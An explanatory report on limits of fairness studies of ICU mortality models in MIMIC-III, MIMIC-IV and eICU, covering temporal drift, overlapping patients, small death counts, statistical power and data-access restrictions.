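This kind of selection probably doesn't explain why some models rank Black patients less accurately in Boston. The estimates in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* suggest that Black patients enter intensive care at a lower risk than White patients, which should make them easier to rank.

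### Data that end in 2012

Intensive care changed while the hospital was collecting the data. After a Belgian trial in 2001, many ICUs kept patients' blood glucose within a narrow range. They relaxed this practice after a larger trial in 2009 found that it raised mortality. Glucose is one of the benchmark's 17 inputs, so the same reading could reflect different treatment in 2004 and 2011.

Hospital data have also changed since MIMIC-III was collected. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 billing codes in October 2015, so a phenotype model trained on MIMIC-III predicts labels that hospitals no longer assign. Most states have expanded Medicaid since 2014, and from 2020 intensive care units treated many patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the database.

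Such changes are hard to trace within MIMIC-III because the shifted dates hide the calendar year. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, write that the year has since proved more useful than the season and day of the week, so MIMIC-IV roughly preserves the year instead.

An analyst can compare patients from before and after the hospital changed its bedside record system in 2008, but the comparison mixes changes in care with changes in software. For example, the two systems recorded fluid intake so differently that Johnson and colleagues left the data in separate tables.

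There are also too few deaths to compare the two periods reliably. If each system covered half of the benchmark's deaths, there would be about 92 among Black patients in each period. Assuming an average recall of 35%, a study of the whole cohort would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the Black–White recall gap between periods only if the gap changed by about 21 points, so it could miss a gap that doubled or disappeared.

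### Two newer databases

MIMIC-IV has later records from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, and the eICU database covers hospitals across the US that used a remote monitoring service from Philips. Neither database is a random sample of US intensive care patients.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One in Boston | The same one | 208 across the US |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
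| ICU stays | 61,532 | 94,458 | About 200,000 |
| Calendar year | Hidden | Three-year period | Year of discharge |
| Race and ethnicity | One field, 41 labels | One field, detailed labels | One field, six choices |
| Sex | Male, female | Male, female | Male, female, other, unknown |
| Payer | Medicare, Medicaid, private, government, self-pay | Medicare, Medicaid, private, self-pay, no charge, other | None in the patient table |
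| Deaths after discharge | Social Security records | State records, up to one year | None in the patient table |

ICU stays are not quite comparable between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III joins ICU admissions within 24 hours of each other, but MIMIC-IV keeps them separate unless the patient moved directly from one ICU bed to another. The same patient can therefore have one stay in MIMIC-III and two in MIMIC-IV.

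The documentation of eICU's *patient* table lists "Other/Unknown" as a single ethnicity, so researchers can't separate patients of other backgrounds from those whose race the hospital didn't record. That distinction matters a great deal in the Boston data. The table also has no insurance field, so researchers can't easily use eICU to test the gaps between payers, which are the most consistent gaps in MIMIC-III.

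Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, released in July 2024, was the first to separate private insurance, self-pay and free care from "other" in the insurance field. *MIMIC-IF* compares patients on Medicare or Medicaid with a group described as private, but its table of patients lists that group as "Other". The group contains 49% of the patients and probably includes people with no insurance.

### The same patients twice

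MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both contain the hospital's intensive care patients from 2008 to 2012. *MIMIC-IF* used MIMIC-IV data from 2008 to 2019, so if admissions were spread evenly, at least a third of its patients are also in MIMIC-III. A gap that appears in both databases may be partly due to counting the same deaths twice. MIMIC-IV's creators gave every patient a new number, so researchers can't remove the shared patients on their own.

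Johnson, Pollard and Mark released the CareVue subset to avoid patient overlap between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They started with the MIMIC-III stays from the older record system, which cover 2001 to 2008, and removed the 6,636 people who also had a hospital admission in version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the removal makes the remaining patients look more likely to die. Someone who died in 2005 couldn't return in 2010, so everyone removed had survived their earlier stay.

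The effect may also differ between ethnic groups. Black patients in the benchmark have more ICU stays each than White patients, so they may also be more likely to return. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 129 White patients and 92 Black patients die. If 20% of the White survivors and 30% of the Black survivors return later and drop out, the death rate rises from 12.9% to 15.6% for White patients and from 9.2% to 12.6% for Black patients. The difference between the groups shrinks from 3.7 to 3.0 percentage points, although the patients' care and health haven't changed.

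The subset no longer matches the current version of MIMIC-IV exactly, either. Version 3.0 added stays from 2020 to 2022, so a patient treated in 2005 and again in 2021, but not in between, can be in both datasets, though there are probably few such patients. In November 2022, the makers also withdrew 15,748 patients from MIMIC-IV, 5% of those in version 2.0, to keep as a private test set. The subset may therefore have excluded around 300 people who are no longer in the public MIMIC-IV.

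Researchers could also test a model trained on all of MIMIC-III using only patients whose first admission in MIMIC-IV was in 2014 or later. This would exclude everyone admitted during the years the two databases share, leaving only a possible overlap with people treated before 2008. The test data would still come from the same hospital.

The problem of shared patients also affects older evidence. According to MIMIC's documentation, MIMIC-III incorporates the data in MIMIC-II, so the high mortality that Mundkur and colleagues found among MIMIC-II patients of unknown race comes largely from people who are also in MIMIC-III. MIMIC-II took its demographic details from the ICU's database and MIMIC-III takes them from the hospital's, so the finding is still useful evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on how one system recorded race.

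### Mortality in MIMIC-IV

*MIMIC-IF* predicted in-hospital death from the first 24 hours of data from each patient's first ICU stay. The table compares its numbers with those of the MIMIC-III benchmark. The last column assumes its random 20% test set had the same mix as the whole cohort.

| Group | Deaths in MIMIC-III benchmark (approx.) | Patients in *MIMIC-IF* | Deaths | Death rate | Expected deaths in test set |
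|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,941 | 29,334 | 1,924 | 6.6% | 385 |
| Black | 185 | 3,942 | 234 | 5.9% | 47 |
| Hispanic | 55 | 1,512 | 80 | 5.3% | 16 |
| Asian | 68 | 1,251 | 104 | 8.3% | 21 |
| Other | 544, including unknown | 2,046 | 132 | 6.5% | 26 |
| Unknown or unable to obtain | In Other | 4,852 | 712 | 14.7% | 142 |

(There were also 68 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, of whom two died.)

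*MIMIC-IF* has more than twice as many patients as the benchmark, but slightly fewer deaths among White patients and only 49 more among Black patients. It also includes stays shorter than the benchmark's 48-hour minimum, and most of the patients added this way survive.

Patients of unknown race make up 11% of the cohort and 22% of the deaths, which supports the finding from MIMIC-III that race is missing more often for patients who die. *MIMIC-IF* drops these patients before comparing groups. As in the benchmark, Asian patients have the highest death rate of the four named groups and Hispanic patients the lowest, but the difference between Black and White patients is much smaller than in the benchmark.

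*MIMIC-IF* tested five kinds of neural network. The smallest group in its comparisons, by the counts above, is Asian patients.

| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, worst group | AUROC, smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.932 |
| TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.948 |
| Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.953 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.968 |

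Three of the five models ranked Asian patients more accurately than patients overall. This is some evidence against Wang and colleagues' finding that their sepsis models did little better than guessing for Asian patients in MIMIC-III, although the two studies had different patients and inputs.

The clearest pattern is that all the models were more accurate for patients under 55 than for older ones. Across the 16 groups by age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and marital status, AUROC had a correlation of −0.92 with the death rate. The reported p-value, below 0.00001, is too small because the same patients appear in several groups. A group with few mild cases will have both a higher death rate and a lower AUROC, as in the admission example above, even though a higher death rate doesn't lower AUROC by itself. Older patients may well be such a group.

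*MIMIC-IF* does not support the Black–White gap in ranking from the MIMIC-III benchmark. It describes its models as quite fair across ethnic groups. But its test set has about 47 deaths among Black patients, so the AUROC gap from White patients would have to be about 0.07 for the study to detect it 80% of the time. For Asian and Hispanic patients, the gap would have to be about 0.10 and 0.12, respectively. A maximum gap of 0.08 across all attributes is therefore weak evidence that the models are fair to the smaller groups.

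The results for cancer patients show the same problem. Among people with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, AUROC for Asian patients, the smallest group, ranged from 0.55 with AutoInt to 0.86 with IMV-LSTM. If 2.9% of the cancer patients are Asian, as in the whole cohort, the test set contains only about three deaths among them.

The models' high AUROCs are a poor guide to what a hospital could achieve, because the inputs include flags for existing illnesses taken from billing codes, which a doctor wouldn't have after 24 hours. Some of the flags also look wrong. Only 131 of the 43,005 patients are flagged as having high blood pressure, though it is the most common condition in the MIMIC-III phenotype task, and none is flagged as having depression.

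*MIMIC-IF* also found that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to receive breathing support, which here includes ordinary oxygen, and received it for less time. Boag and colleagues found that Black patients in MIMIC-III received longer invasive treatment near the end of life. These findings could both be true despite the apparent conflict, since most ICU patients survive and the Black and Hispanic patients in *MIMIC-IF* died less often. The comparison doesn't adjust for how sick the patients were.

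### Emergency admissions and combined groups

Studying emergency visits avoids the problem of having too few deaths, because hospital admission is a much more common outcome. Researchers tested models that predict admission, using data from 160,016 visits to the same Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They asked whether correcting a model for race and sex separately also fixes its errors for groups defined by both, such as Black women.

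One correction adjusts the finished scores by shifting the predictions for each group within each score band until their average is within one percentage point of the observed admission rate. Applying it to race and sex separately cut the average calibration error in the combined groups by 10.6% for the adult hospital and 22.7% for the children's hospital. Applying it to each combination of race and sex cut the error by 21.2% and 27.2%. AUROC hardly changed.

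The researchers also trained models to reduce the highest share of missed admissions in any group. At the adult hospital, using combined groups lowered the shares of missed admissions by 11% compared with the uncorrected model, and by 3.5% more than treating race and sex separately. These are relative changes, so an 11% reduction would take a group from 30% missed admissions to about 27%.

This is more encouraging than the attempts to correct mortality models on MIMIC-III, where ordinary training usually did as well or better. The findings don't conflict, because the task and the amount of data are so different. The smallest combined group in the adult data, American Indian and Alaska Native men, had about 176 visits, while in *MIMIC-IF* only two American Indian and Alaska Native patients of either sex died. Even with so many visits, the correction under very strict settings fit the training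 patients but did not fully carry over to the test patients.

The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁶, come from 100 random splits of the same visits, so they are evidence that the result is repeatable on these patients, but not that it would hold at another hospital. Staff also decide who is admitted. If they send home too many sick patients from one group, a model can match those decisions perfectly and still miss people in that group who needed admission.

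### Do the larger databases have enough deaths?

For mortality, MIMIC-IV makes disparities easier to detect, but by less than its size suggests. If all of *MIMIC-IF*'s patients were tested through cross-validation, the smallest reliably detectable recall gaps from White patients would be about 9 points for Black, 13 for Asian and 15 for Hispanic patients. With the whole MIMIC-III benchmark, they are 10, 16 and 18 points.

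*MIMIC-IF* used an early release with 50,048 ICU patients, and the current release has 65,366. If deaths have grown in proportion, the smallest detectable gaps would fall to about 8, 12 and 13 points. Researchers who count admissions for this calculation should check for duplicates because, according to MIMIC's documentation, the hospital sometimes opens a second account for an organ donor who has already died.

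eICU has many more deaths. Sarkar and colleagues had 1,219 among Black patients in their eICU data, enough to detect a recall gap of about 4 points. For a gap of 10 points, a group needs roughly 200 deaths. If 9% of patients die, that takes about 2,200 stays, or 1.8% of the 122,919 in their analysis. Hispanic patients probably exceed that share, and Asian patients are likely to be close to it. These figures apply to existing severity scores, which researchers can test on everyone. A new model with a 20% test set would have about 244 deaths among Black patients and far fewer in the other groups.

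Pooling data from many hospitals can produce a Black–White gap in model performance even if no single hospital has one. This happens if a model does badly for everyone at a few hospitals and those hospitals treat many Black patients. eICU identifies the hospital for each stay, so researchers can compare patients within hospitals. But with 1,219 deaths across 208 hospitals, an average of about six each, they would have to combine the within-hospital comparisons and could not say much about any one hospital.

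### Who can still use MIMIC-III?

Approved researchers can still use MIMIC-III, whose current version dates from September 2016. The country restrictions of 2025 have made it harder to say who can check a result. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) explains that the platform blocks users by internet address, affiliation and legal status as "covered persons", a category that can include people outside the restricted countries. The announcement doesn't name the affected datasets, but MIMIC-III is probably one of them because it contains detailed health records and requires approval.

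A separate National Institutes of Health (NIH) rule, the *Implementation Update*, has barred institutions in the same countries from NIH's own controlled repositories since April 2025. In March 2025, PhysioNet posted a notice that NIH was reviewing the PhysioNet repository for possible changes to comply with directives from the US administration. The notice gave no details, and MIMIC-III has had no new version since.

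Researchers still publish on group differences in MIMIC-III. Roller and colleagues used it in 2025, Ahsan and Wallace used it for part of their work that year, and Moulaeifard and colleagues used it in 2026. Others, including Noman and colleagues, have moved to MIMIC-IV. No one seems to have published a count of how many new fairness papers use each database. The "Cited by" lists that PhysioNet added to its dataset pages in October 2026 should make counting easier, but they can miss papers that use the data without citing it.
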